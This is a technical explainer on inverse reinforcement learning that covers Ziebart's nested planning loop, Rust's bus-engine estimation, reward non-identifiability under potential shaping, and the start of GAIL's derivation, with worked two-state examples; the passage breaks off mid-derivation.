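# Inverse reinforcement learning without a nested planning loop, and what it gives up in reward identifiability

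## Why does inferring a reward usually mean solving the planning problem again and again?

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of an agent's choices and infers a reward function that would account for them. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and act. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The literature calls the observed agent the expert, even if it performs poorly. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the approach suits tasks such as driving, which people can perform easily but for which they would struggle to write down a reward. Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, to recover the costs and preferences behind decisions such as when to replace a machine.

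To check whether a candidate reward explains the behaviour, the classical methods first compute how an agent with that reward would act. This is itself a planning problem, and solving it afresh for every candidate takes a lot of computation. Several later methods avoid the repetition, including GAIL (Ho and Ermon, 2016, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*), adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL, 2017) and inverse soft-Q learning (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021, *IQ-Learn*). These methods can handle much larger problems, but it is not obvious that their output is a reward in the classical sense. That matters to anyone who wants to use the output as evidence about an agent's goals, for instance in a score that rates an agent as goal-directed when a short statement of a goal allows a short description of its behaviour.

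### Rewards, policies and the soft Bellman equation

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. These transition probabilities are called the dynamics. A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, and a policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent looks roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, which is two steps at γ = 0.5 and a hundred at γ = 0.99.

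Real agents sometimes make mistakes. If a model assumes that the expert always takes the best action, it gives every mistake probability zero, so a single poor choice in the data rules out every reward under which that choice was a mistake. Most modern work therefore assumes that the expert maximises discounted reward plus entropy. The entropy of a policy in a state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is larger when the policy spreads its choices more evenly. Every action then has nonzero probability, and the model can treat poor choices as random mistakes.

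Two functions describe how such an agent plans. The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the reward plus entropy that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and the soft value V(s) is what it can expect from s before choosing. They satisfy

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over actions a

and the two lines together make up the soft Bellman equation. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials comes from a small optimisation inside each state. If an agent may choose any probabilities over its actions, and wants the average of Q plus the entropy to be as large as possible, the best probabilities are proportional to exp Q(s,a) and the maximum it reaches is exactly that logarithm. It behaves like a softened maximum: it is never below the largest Q and never above it by more than the logarithm of the number of actions. The resulting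 soft-optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the soft advantage, so the soft advantage of an action equals its log-probability.

Q depends on V at the next states, and V depends on Q. Computing either one for a given reward therefore requires solving a system of equations over all states at once, which is the planning problem.

### A world with two states

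Take two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and "move" takes it to the other state, without fail. The reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, whatever the action, and γ = 0.5. The soft Bellman equation then gives

Q(A, stay) = 0.5 V(A) and Q(A, move) = 0.5 V(B)

Q(B, stay) = 1 + 0.5 V(B) and Q(B, move) = 1 + 0.5 V(A).

From either state the agent can reach the same two destinations, so the states differ only by the reward of 1, and V(B) = V(A) + 1. Substituting this into the expression for V(A) gives V(A) = 0.5 V(A) + log(1 + e^0.5), so V(A) = 2 log(1 + e^0.5) = 1.948 and V(B) = 2.948. In A the Q-values are 0.974 for staying and 1.474 for moving; in B they are 2.474 for staying and 1.974 for moving. The agent goes to B with probability 0.622 from either state, since exp(1.474 − 1.948) = exp(2.474 − 2.948) = 0.622. Of the value of 1.948 in A, 0.622 is discounted reward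 and the remaining 1.326 is entropy.

If the reward in B rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, the value of A rises to 2.627 and Q(A, stay) rises from 0.974 to 1.313. Staying in A still earns nothing and still leads back to A, but the agent can go to B later, and B is now worth more. Changing the reward in one state can therefore change the Q-value of every action from which that state can be reached, so an algorithm that tries a new reward cannot update the old solution only where the reward changed.

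This world can be solved by hand because it is symmetric. In general, soft value iteration starts from a guess, such as V = 0 everywhere, and repeatedly applies the two lines of the soft Bellman equation to all states. Here the first four sweeps give V(A) values of 0.693, 1.321, 1.634 and 1.791, and after twelve sweeps the values of both states are within 0.001 of the solution.

### Ziebart's outer and inner loops

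The classical methods follow a chain. A reward determines Q, Q determines the soft-optimal policy, and the policy assigns a probability to the actions on record. Rewards that assign a higher probability explain the behaviour better. Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the most popular formulation according to Gleave and Toyer, climbs towards the best reward in the following way:

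1. Start with some reward r, described by a list of parameters θ.
2. Run soft value iteration to the end for this reward, and obtain its soft-optimal policy.
3. Follow that policy forward through the dynamics, and compute how much discounted weight it puts on whatever features the reward depends on, such as time spent in B.
4. Subtract this from the expert's own discounted feature counts, take a step in θ along the difference, and go back to step 2.

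Step 2 is the inner planning loop, and the other steps form the outer loop. Ziebart originally derived the scheme differently, by looking for the policy with the greatest entropy among all those whose feature counts match the expert's. The reward parameters appeared as the multipliers that enforce the match. Gleave and Toyer show that for rewards linear in θ, solving this entropy problem is the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, provided that the log-likelihood weights the action at time t by γ^t.

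The likelihood has a form which shows exactly where the planning comes in. With deterministic transitions, the log-probability of each action is r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s). Weight these terms by γ^t, add them along a trajectory, and all the intermediate values cancel. What remains is

discounted log-likelihood = discounted reward along the record − V(initial state).

With random transitions, the identity holds on average over the dynamics. The first term depends only on the record and the candidate reward. The second is the solution of the planning problem. Without it, the search would fail because inflating the reward could make the first term arbitrarily large. The table applies the formula to an expert in the two-state world who starts in A and goes to B with probability 0.622. Each row required solving the soft Bellman equation separately.

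| Candidate reward in B | V(A) | V(B) | Probability of going to B | Expected discounted log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.948 | −0.052 | 0.378 | −1.571 |
| 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0.500 | −1.386 |
| 1 | 1.948 | 2.948 | 0.622 | −1.326 |
| 2 | 2.627 | 4.627 | 0.731 | −1.382 |

Ziebart's loop finds the maximum without a table. It starts with a reward of 0 in B, for which the soft-optimal policy chooses each action with equal probability. The discounted number of visits to B is then 0.5, compared with the expert's 0.622. With a step size of 8, the estimate goes from 0 to 0.980 and then to 0.999, and the loop solves the planning problem again before each step. The estimate is unique only because the candidates differ in a single number. If every state and action had its own free reward, many candidates would tie, including all those that differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′)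 − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state.

The first version of Ziebart's model, from 2008, gives each trajectory a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward. When the environment involves chance, this implies an expert who takes unwise risks, because a lucky outcome with high reward gets a high probability even if no action could have guaranteed it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the 2010 version removes the bonus for randomness in the environment by counting only the entropy of the agent's own choices, given what it has seen so far. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that the two versions are identical when transitions are deterministic, so either works for the two-state world.

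### Rust's bus engines

The same nesting is older than the machine-learning literature. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin, who decided each month whether to replace each bus's engine. The state was the mileage since the last replacement. Rust wanted to infer how much Zurcher thought a replacement cost and how fast he thought operating costs rose with mileage. In a footnote, he calls this solving the "inverse" of the standard maintenance problem.

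Rust attributed Zurcher's inconsistency to things Zurcher sees each month about each option that the economist does not, such as a driver's complaint or a full workshop. The model adds this information to the payoff as a random shock. If the shocks follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, the probability that an option is best is proportional to exp Q. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that with shocks of unit scale and mean zero, this model has the same Q-function and policy as the entropy model. An economist cannot distinguish the two models from records of states and actions, so results about either apply to the other.

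Rust first fitted the mileage transitions from odometer readings, which required no planning. He then chose values for the cost parameters, and an inner algorithm solved the Bellman equation for those values on a grid of 90 mileage intervals. The solution gave the probability of replacement at each mileage, and these probabilities gave the likelihood of Zurcher's decisions. An outer hill-climbing algorithm changed the cost parameters to raise the likelihood, and every change required solving the Bellman equation again. Finally, Rust re-estimated the costs and transitions together. He called this the nested fixed point algorithm because the solution of the Bellman equation is a fixed point, a function that the equation maps to itself.

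### What the loop costs

One sweep of soft value iteration visits every state and action, so its running time grows with the number of states times the number of actions. If transitions are random, it also grows with the number of possible next states. The number of sweeps depends on the discount factor γ. If two guesses for Q differ by at most some amount, their soft values differ by no more than that amount, and discounting shrinks the difference by the factor γ. Each sweep therefore multiplies the worst error by at most γ, and Kang puts the number of sweeps needed for an error of ε on the order of log(1/ε)/(1−γ). Guaranteeing a thousandfold reduction in error takes 10 sweeps at γ = 0.5, 688 at γ = 0.99, and about 69,000 at γ = 0.9999, the value Rust used for monthly decisions.

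Rust avoided the 69,000 sweeps by using a Newton method that reached the fixed point in two iterations, each of which solves a system of linear equations over all 90 grid points. This removes most of the dependence on γ, but the time for a general linear solve grows with the cube of the number of states. With some 16,000 monthly observations on an IBM PC, finding the fixed point took about 60 of the 240 seconds needed to evaluate the likelihood and its derivatives once, so the inner loop was not prohibitively slow.

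Each solve takes much more computation as state variables are added. A grid with spacing h in d dimensions has on the order of h^−d points. Rust's 90 mileage intervals become 8,100 points with a second variable at the same resolution and 729,000 with a third. Starting each solve from the previous solution saves sweeps, but every sweep still covers the whole grid. The planner also needs the transition probabilities, and if these are estimated, the errors carry into the values and then into the reward. For a robot with dozens of joint angles, no grid is feasible, and the inner step becomes a full run of reinforcement learning by trial and error. Ho and Ermon describe many inverse methods as "extremely expensive to run" for this reason.

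### Counting visits instead of solving for values

The methods without the loop mostly work with another object, the occupancy measure ρ(s,a), the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) π(a|s) Σ γ^t P(state at time t is s), summed over t from 0.

The factor 1−γ makes the entries sum to 1, though some authors leave it out. In the two-state world, for the soft-optimal agent that starts in A, the entries are 0.429 for moving from A, 0.260 for staying in A, 0.194 for staying in B and 0.118 for moving from B.

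This table has two useful properties. First, a policy's discounted reward is linear in ρ, because it equals the sum of ρ(s,a) r(s,a) divided by 1−γ. Here the entries for B sum to 0.311, and 0.311/0.5 gives the 0.622 found earlier. Second, each valid occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, and dividing each entry by the total for its state recovers that policy (0.429/0.689 = 0.622). A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore matches the expert's policy in every state the expert visits. It can estimate the expert's occupancy measure by counting visits in the record, and the definition of that measure does not involve the reward.

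### Policy likelihood and reward likelihood

Suppose the expert starts in A, moves to B, stays there twice and moves back to A. A policy that chooses B with probability 0.622 in either state assigns these four choices the probability 0.622³ × 0.378 = 0.091. This probability of the observed actions under a given policy is called the policy likelihood, and it can be computed from any table of action probabilities. Replacing 0.622 with 0.75 raises it slightly, to 0.105. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, chooses a policy by maximising this likelihood directly, without a reward. Even if the policy is written in terms of a Q-function, the fit determines Q only up to a constant in each state, because adding such a constant doesn't change the action probabilities. Given a reward, the Bellman equation fixes these constants.

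A reward likelihood is the probability of the same actions under the policy that a stated planner computes from a given reward. With the soft-optimal planner, it is again 0.091 for a reward of 1 in B, and 0.033 for a reward of −1. Unlike a policy likelihood, it depends on the planner and on the effects of actions. If the planner always takes the best action, the likelihood for a reward of 1 drops to zero, because such an agent would never leave B. If "move" fails half the time, the soft-optimal agent with the same reward chooses to move from A with probability 0.583, while a fixed policy table still gives 0.622.

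Rust's estimates show how much an inferred reward can depend on the planner. He fitted the model twice to the 3,864 monthly observations on his newest buses, once with a planner that looks far ahead (γ = 0.9999) and once with a myopic one that considers only the current month (γ = 0). The two versions predict Zurcher's decisions almost equally well. Their log-likelihoods were −2708.4 and −2710.7, a difference just large enough to reject the myopic version at the 5 per cent level. But the estimated parameter for the growth of operating costs was 4.8 with the far-sighted planner and 109.9 with the myopic one, more than twenty times as large.

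Computing the likelihood of one fixed reward requires solving the planning problem once. Searching over rewards by likelihood requires solving it hundreds of times, unless the estimator treats the Bellman equation as a constraint and solves for the reward and values together. An estimator can therefore drop the nested loop without dropping the planner, and only dropping the planner leaves the reward without a likelihood.

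## What can behaviour reveal about a reward even when planning costs nothing?

Even if planning were instant and unlimited demonstrations revealed the expert's exact policy, an observer who knew the dynamics would still find many rewards consistent with that policy. This ambiguity is inherent in the problem, so it is the fair baseline for methods that drop the inner planning loop. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the ambiguity from the assumed link between reward and behaviour, independently of any algorithm. Its results therefore apply to every method that assumes the same link, whether or not the method plans.

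### Why potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged

Take a reward r with soft Q-function Q and soft value V, and choose any function Φ of the state. Write E for the average over the next states that can follow s and a. The shaped reward is then

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Kang proves that r̃ has the same soft-optimal policy as r by guessing the new Q-function and checking the guess. The guess is Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, subtracting it lowers the log of the sum of exponentials by exactly Φ(s), and the new soft value is Ṽ(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). The soft Bellman equation for r̃ then requires Q̃(s,a) to equal

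r̃(s,a) + γE[Ṽ(s′)] = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′)] − γE[Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s),

and it does. There is no second solution, because each sweep of soft value iteration shrinks the distance between any two candidates by the factor γ. The soft advantage is Q̃ − Ṽ = Q − V, from which Φ has dropped out, so every action keeps its probability.

The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it moves to s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later. That loss is discounted by γ, so the two cancel.

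In the two-state world, let Φ be 0 in A and −φ in B, for any number φ. The reward of 1 in B becomes

(1+φ)·1[s=B] − 0.5φ·1[s′=B],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The value of A stays at 1.948, and the value of B becomes 2.948 + φ. Moving from A now has a Q-value of −0.5φ + 0.5(2.948 + φ) = 1.474, as before, and staying there still has 0.974. In B, both Q-values rise by φ. The agent therefore goes to B with probability 0.622 for every φ, although the rewards look very different:

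| φ | Staying in A | Moving from A | Staying in B | Moving from B | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4.948 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.948 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.948 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.948 |

With φ = 0, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in B. With φ = −1, it gets 0.5 for each step that ends in B and nothing for a step merely because it starts there. With φ = 2, it gets its largest single-step reward for leaving B.

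### One free number per state

No reward outside this family explains the behaviour. Solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward, with log π(a|s) + V(s) in place of Q(s,a), gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

which every reward consistent with the policy π must satisfy for its own V. The formula also works in the other direction. Pick any function v of the state, put it in place of V, and define r by the formula. Then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) solves the soft Bellman equation, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1 and the log of the sum of exp Q is therefore v(s). Every v yields exactly one reward that has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value.

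Cao, Cohen and Szpruch state this as a theorem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Magnac and Thesmar had already derived the equivalent result in economics, in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), which gives the "exact degree of underidentification" of models like Rust's. If v₁ and v₂ give two rewards consistent with the same policy, those rewards differ by potential shaping with Φ = v₂ − v₁, so the rewards consistent with a policy form exactly one shaping class.

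Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward consists of |S|·|A| numbers. The policy supplies |A| − 1 independent probabilities per state, which leaves one free number per state. In the two-state world, the reward has four numbers and the policy fixes two. The remaining two are φ and a constant added to every reward. On Rust's grid of 90 mileage intervals, an unrestricted payoff for keeping or replacing the engine has 180 numbers, and the replacement probabilities fix 90 of them. Rust obtained definite estimates because he allowed only a few cost parameters.

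The information is lost in the step from the soft Q-function to the policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the soft Q-function still determines the expected reward of every state-action pair, given the dynamics. The policy does not determine the level of Q in each state, and without that level an observer cannot tell how much of an action's appeal comes from immediate reward and how much from future reward. In the row φ = −1, A and B have the same value, so looking ahead makes no difference to the agent. A far-sighted expert who wants to be in B and a short-sighted one who gets 0.5 for each step towards it behave identically.

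Later work has extended the theorem without shrinking the class of possible rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the finite-horizon version, where the policy may vary over time and the free function has a separate value for each state at each step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the theorem for general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In that setting, the reward can also change freely on state-action pairs that the expert reaches with probability zero.

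### What the expert's mistakes reveal

An expert who never makes a mistake reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes does. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. These always include the zero reward and any constant reward, because both make every policy equally good. Martin adds in his lecture slides that if a policy is optimal for one reward, it is also optimal for any positive multiple of that reward.

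Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Any function of the state can be the optimal value, as long as the optimal actions attain it and every other action falls short, by any positive amount. If the expert in the two-state world always heads for B, a reward of 0.01 in B fits as well as a reward of 1,000. The zero reward would fit too, but they exclude it by assuming that the expert sometimes takes every optimal action, so an action that never appears must be worse.

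Under the soft-optimal model, choice probabilities determine the size of the differences between Q-values. If an expert goes to B with probability 0.622, the Q-value of that choice is log(0.622/0.378) = 0.5 higher than that of the alternative. The zero reward would give a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 5 in B would give 0.924, so the observed behaviour rules out both. But this inference depends on the assumed form of the expert's mistakes. If the expert errs from fatigue or habit, the model still converts the resulting choice frequencies into reward differences. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit either perfect optimality or this kind of noise.

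### Why it matters where the shaping is written

Any reward in the shaping class is enough to predict the expert in the same environment. When the dynamics change, the choice of reward matters, and so does what the shaping term depends on.

Let "move" fail half the time again, which under the original reward lowers the probability of choosing the action that favours B to 0.583. The shaped rewards can carry over to this new world in two ways. One keeps the term −0.5φ·1[s′=B] as written, so the agent receives it only if it actually arrives in B. The other takes the four numbers from the table above, each attached to a state and an action, and uses them unchanged. Solving the soft Bellman equation again for each case gives these probabilities:

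| φ | Shaping written on (s,s′) | Shaping folded into (s,a) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| −1 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
| −2 | 0.583 | 0.661 |

The first column is constant because the proof of invariance holds for any dynamics, as long as the shaping term uses the state that actually follows. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this for plain optimality. It also showed that, apart from positive rescaling, potential shaping is the only change to a reward that is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. The second column varies because folding replaces s′ with the state that followed under the old dynamics. In the row φ = −2, the agent still collects 1 for choosing to move from A, even when the move fails and it never reaches B. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial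 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives the general argument. A folded term is γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s), where T(s,a) is the old destination, so it is no longer potential shaping once the dynamics change.

The row φ = −1 reproduces the expert's old probability of 0.622 exactly. Its rewards are, up to a constant, the log-probabilities of the expert's actions, which the formula for r gives when v is 0 everywhere. With r(s,a) = log π(a|s), a soft value of zero solves the soft Bellman equation under any dynamics, so the agent repeats the old policy even when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled.

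Behaviour recorded in the original world fits both an agent that gets 0.5 for the act of moving from A and one that gets 0.5 for arriving in B, so it cannot show which form of the reward is right. If the reward may depend on s, a and s′ together, behaviour constrains only the average reward over next states, and does not constrain the reward for transitions that never occur. No move fails in the original world, so the reward for a failed move can be anything. Once half the moves fail, that arbitrary number has a weight of one half in the expected reward for moving. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, a reward consistent with the behaviour can have any expected value under the new dynamics. Predictions about a new environment therefore need an assumption about the form of the reward.

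### State-only rewards

One such assumption is that the reward depends only on the current state. Shaping with a function Φ is then possible only if E[Φ(s′)] is the same for every action available in each state. If only constant functions Φ have this property, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, provided that a state-only reward fits the policy.

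In the two-state world, staying in A leads to A and moving leads to B, so Φ(A) must equal Φ(B) and φ must be 0. For deterministic worlds in general, Cao and colleagues express the condition as a rule about links between states. Two states are linked if some state leads to both under different actions. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all states. They are not all connected for a worker whose daytime actions all lead to night-time states and whose night-time actions all lead to daytime states. Adding c to all daytime rewards and subtracting c/γ from all night-time ones changes none of this worker's choices. With random transitions, the rule still works if the actions in each state give as many linearly independent transition distributions as there are possible next states.

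A state-only reward restricts behaviour in ways an observer can check. In the two-state world, it implies the same probability of heading for B from both states, because the two choices compare the same pair of destinations. If an expert went to B from A with probability 0.622 but stayed in B with probability 0.8, no state-only reward would fit. We would expect this pattern if moving took effort. Rust's model also has a reward that depends on the action, since the cost of a new engine comes from the decision to replace it, not from the mileage. AIRL's theorem on separating reward from dynamics assumes a state-only reward, so it does not cover these cases.

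All of this assumes that the discount factor γ is known. Abbring (2020) notes that choice data do not identify γ without further restrictions, and that empirical researchers usually just fix it. The state-only restriction does not identify γ in the two-state world. The log-odds of heading for B equal γ times the difference in reward between B and A, and the record shows only that this product is 0.5. A difference of 1 with γ = 0.5 fits as well as a difference of 0.556 with γ = 0.9.

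### Anchor actions

Economists usually allow rewards to depend on actions and assume instead that they know the reward of one action in every state. We call this the anchor action, a₀, and set its reward to 0. By Kang's version of Magnac and Thesmar's result, the policy, the dynamics and γ then determine the whole reward. The proof has three steps.

1. The ratio of two action probabilities gives the difference of their Q-values: log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀). Only the level of Q(s,a₀) is missing in each state.
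2. Two expressions for that level are available. By the definition of the soft advantage, Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s). By the soft Bellman equation with a reward of 0, Q(s,a₀) = γE[V(s′)], averaged over the states that follow the anchor action. Together they give V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)]. The right-hand side shrinks differences by the factor γ, so exactly one V satisfies the equation.
3. With V known, Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) for every action, and r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

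The equation in step 2 is linear and has the same form as the equation for the value of always taking the anchor action, with −log π(a₀|s) in place of the reward. An estimator needs to solve it only once, so an observer who knows the policy and has an anchor can compute the reward without searching over candidate rewards.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction, since every policy remains possible. This is right for behaviour in the original world, but a wrong anchor can produce wrong predictions when the world changes. Suppose an observer of the two-state world assumes that staying in either state earns 0, when staying in B actually earns 1. Step 2 gives V(A) = 1.948 and V(B) = 0.948. Step 3 then gives a reward of 1 for moving from A and −1 for moving from B, which is the row φ = −2. These rewards fit the record perfectly but predict 0.661 instead of 0.583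 when "move" starts to fail.

Kang's own example of an anchor, replacing the engine in Rust's model, is safer. If a new engine costs the same whatever the mileage of the old one, setting its cost to zero shifts every reward by the same constant and changes no prediction. An anchor's safety depends on whether the observer knows how its reward varies from state to state.

### Watching the agent in a second environment

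Observing a second expert can replace these assumptions about the reward's form. Suppose two experts share a reward r(s,a) but face different dynamics or have different discount factors. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward that contains that expert's unknown value function. Setting the two formulas equal gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, in 2|S| unknowns. Cao and colleagues show that any solution is unique up to a constant when the environments differ enough. If the equations have no solution, the experts cannot share a reward.

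Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "differ enough" into a condition that is easy to compute. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and I the identity matrix. Write the blocks

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

for all actions underneath one another. The pair of experts determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The missing rank corresponds to the constant, which no behaviour can reveal. For the original two-state world paired with the one where half the moves fail, the matrix has four rows and four columns and its rank is 3, as required. The second column of the earlier table shows why this pair works. Each φ predicts a different probability for the second expert, so observing 0.583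 singles out φ = 0.

Rolland and colleagues note that if the experts differ only in discount factor, the condition becomes the one for a state-only reward with a single expert. The two-state world satisfies it. A second expert with γ = 0.9 heads for B with probability 0.711 if φ = 0 and 0.622 if φ = −1. The second expert's behaviour reveals even shaping written on (s,s′), because the term γΦ(s′) contains the first expert's discount factor and cancels only for an agent with the same one.

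A deadline can serve as the second environment. Cao and colleagues, extending earlier work on deterministic worlds, consider an expert whose reward stays the same over time while the number of remaining steps falls. On the last step nothing follows, so the action probabilities depend only on immediate rewards. In the two-state world, an agent that likes being in B would then be indifferent, whereas one with φ = −1 would still head for B with probability 0.622. Two steps are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the observer knows the final state's value.

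Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which the agent's actions don't affect. A bonus for rainy days doesn't change the agent's decisions in such an environment. As long as the weather stays out of the agent's control, the bonus doesn't change predictions of its behaviour either, so this ambiguity only matters to someone who wants to know whether the agent likes rain.

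Even when the rank condition is met, the reward estimate may be unusable. Cao and colleagues warn that the linear system may be ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. If "move" fails in 1 per cent of cases instead of half, the rank is still 3, but the second expert's predicted probabilities under φ = 0 and φ = 1 differ by only 0.0006. Even if the first policy is known exactly, it takes about 670,000 observed choices to reduce the sampling error to the size of that difference. When half the moves fail, the difference is larger and it takes only about 145.

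### Where a nested method puts its assumptions

An analyst who observes one expert in one environment has to choose among the rewards in the shaping class on grounds other than behaviour. A nested method lets the analyst do this directly, by restricting which rewards the outer loop may propose. In the two-state world, Ziebart's loop had to find only one number. If all four state-action rewards had been free, the likelihood would have been flat in two directions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) attributes the same flatness in its own objective to potential shaping, and adds a normalisation that selects a unique reward.

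A softer option is to add a prior over rewards to the log-likelihood. Along the flat directions, the prior alone determines the estimate, however long the record. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly takes a least-squares representative of the class as its estimation target. If that means the smallest sum of squared rewards, the two-state world would yield −0.3 for staying in A, 0.1 for moving from A, 0.3 for staying in B and −0.1 for moving from B. This reward fits perfectly, but it predicts 0.615 instead of 0.583 when half the moves fail. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* considers priors on sparsity and rank. Sparsity would not single out one reward here, since the rewards for φ = 0, −1 and −2 all have two nonzero entries and no member of the class has fewer. Another possible criterion is simplicity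 in a broader sense, which would need a description-length score to make it precise.

None of these choices is right in general, but in a nested method each is visible and applies to the reward itself. Methods without the loop search over policies, classifiers or Q-functions instead, and restricting one of those restricts the reward in a different way. In the two-state world, for example, the true reward takes two values and depends only on the state, while its soft Q-function takes four values and also depends on the action. If an analyst can no longer propose the reward, it is unclear where to make the assumption that selects one member of the shaping class.

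## How does generative adversarial imitation avoid the inner loop, and what does its discriminator contain?

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy alongside a classifier, called the discriminator, that estimates whether a state-action pair came from the learner or the expert. Training adjusts the policy to make the learner's pairs harder to distinguish from the expert's, without ever proposing a reward and then planning on it. Ho and Ermon derived this scheme from the classical inverse reinforcement learning problem, and their derivation shows that it still makes an assumption about the reward, in the form of a penalty on costs.

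### Planning on an inferred cost amounts to matching visits

Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are negative rewards. They also leave the factor 1−γ out of the occupancy measure, so that the sum of ρ(s,a) c(s,a) is the discounted cost. Write ρ_π for the learner's occupancy measure, ρ_E for the expert's, H(π) for the learner's discounted entropy, and ψ(c) for a convex penalty on costs, the cost regulariser. Inference and planning then both work on one expression:

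L(π,c) = Σ (ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) c(s,a) − H(π) − ψ(c), summed over state-action pairs.

Planning finds the policy that minimizes L for a given cost. Inference finds the cost that maximizes this minimum, which means a cost under which the expert does well and other policies do badly. This order requires an inner planning loop, because L must be minimized over policies for each candidate cost.

L is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, and for such functions the order makes no difference. Ho and Ermon therefore fix the policy first and let the cost respond. The most that the cost can add is

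ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c of [ Σ (ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) c(s,a) − ψ(c) ],

and this function ψ\* is the convex conjugate of ψ. Imagine an opponent who sees where the learner's visits differ from the expert's and sets a price on every state-action pair, so that the learner pays as much as possible more than the expert. The opponent has to pay ψ(c) for the price list, and ψ\* is the best net gain. If ψ is half the sum of the squared costs, for example, ψ\* is half the sum of the squared differences in visits.

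Inferring a cost and then planning on it therefore yields the policy that minimises ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π). This policy is unique because the entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure. The cost no longer appears in the problem, and the regulariser ψ determines how much each kind of mismatch between the policy's visits and the expert's counts.

If ψ is constant, the opponent can choose arbitrarily large costs, so the learner must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly to avoid an infinite penalty. The costs act as multipliers, like the reward parameters in Ziebart's derivation, and Ho and Ermon read his loop as dual ascent, a step-by-step adjustment of these multipliers. Exact matching is of little use with real data because a finite record leaves most of a large state space unvisited, and the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the data.

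Another choice of ψ is zero for costs that are weighted sums of a few chosen features and infinite for all others. This reproduces earlier apprenticeship learning methods, which scale well but can fail to imitate an expert whose cost is not a weighted sum of those features.

### One regulariser turns the problem into classification

GAIL uses a regulariser that allows any cost as long as it is negative:

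ψ(c) = Σ ρ_E(s,a) g(c(s,a)), with g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c) for c < 0.

The penalty becomes large when the expert's own state-action pairs have costs close to zero, the highest value allowed. Put this into the definition of ψ\*. The terms −ρ_E c and +ρ_E c cancel, and each state-action pair contributes the maximum over c of ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c). Now write D for e^c, which lies between 0 and 1:

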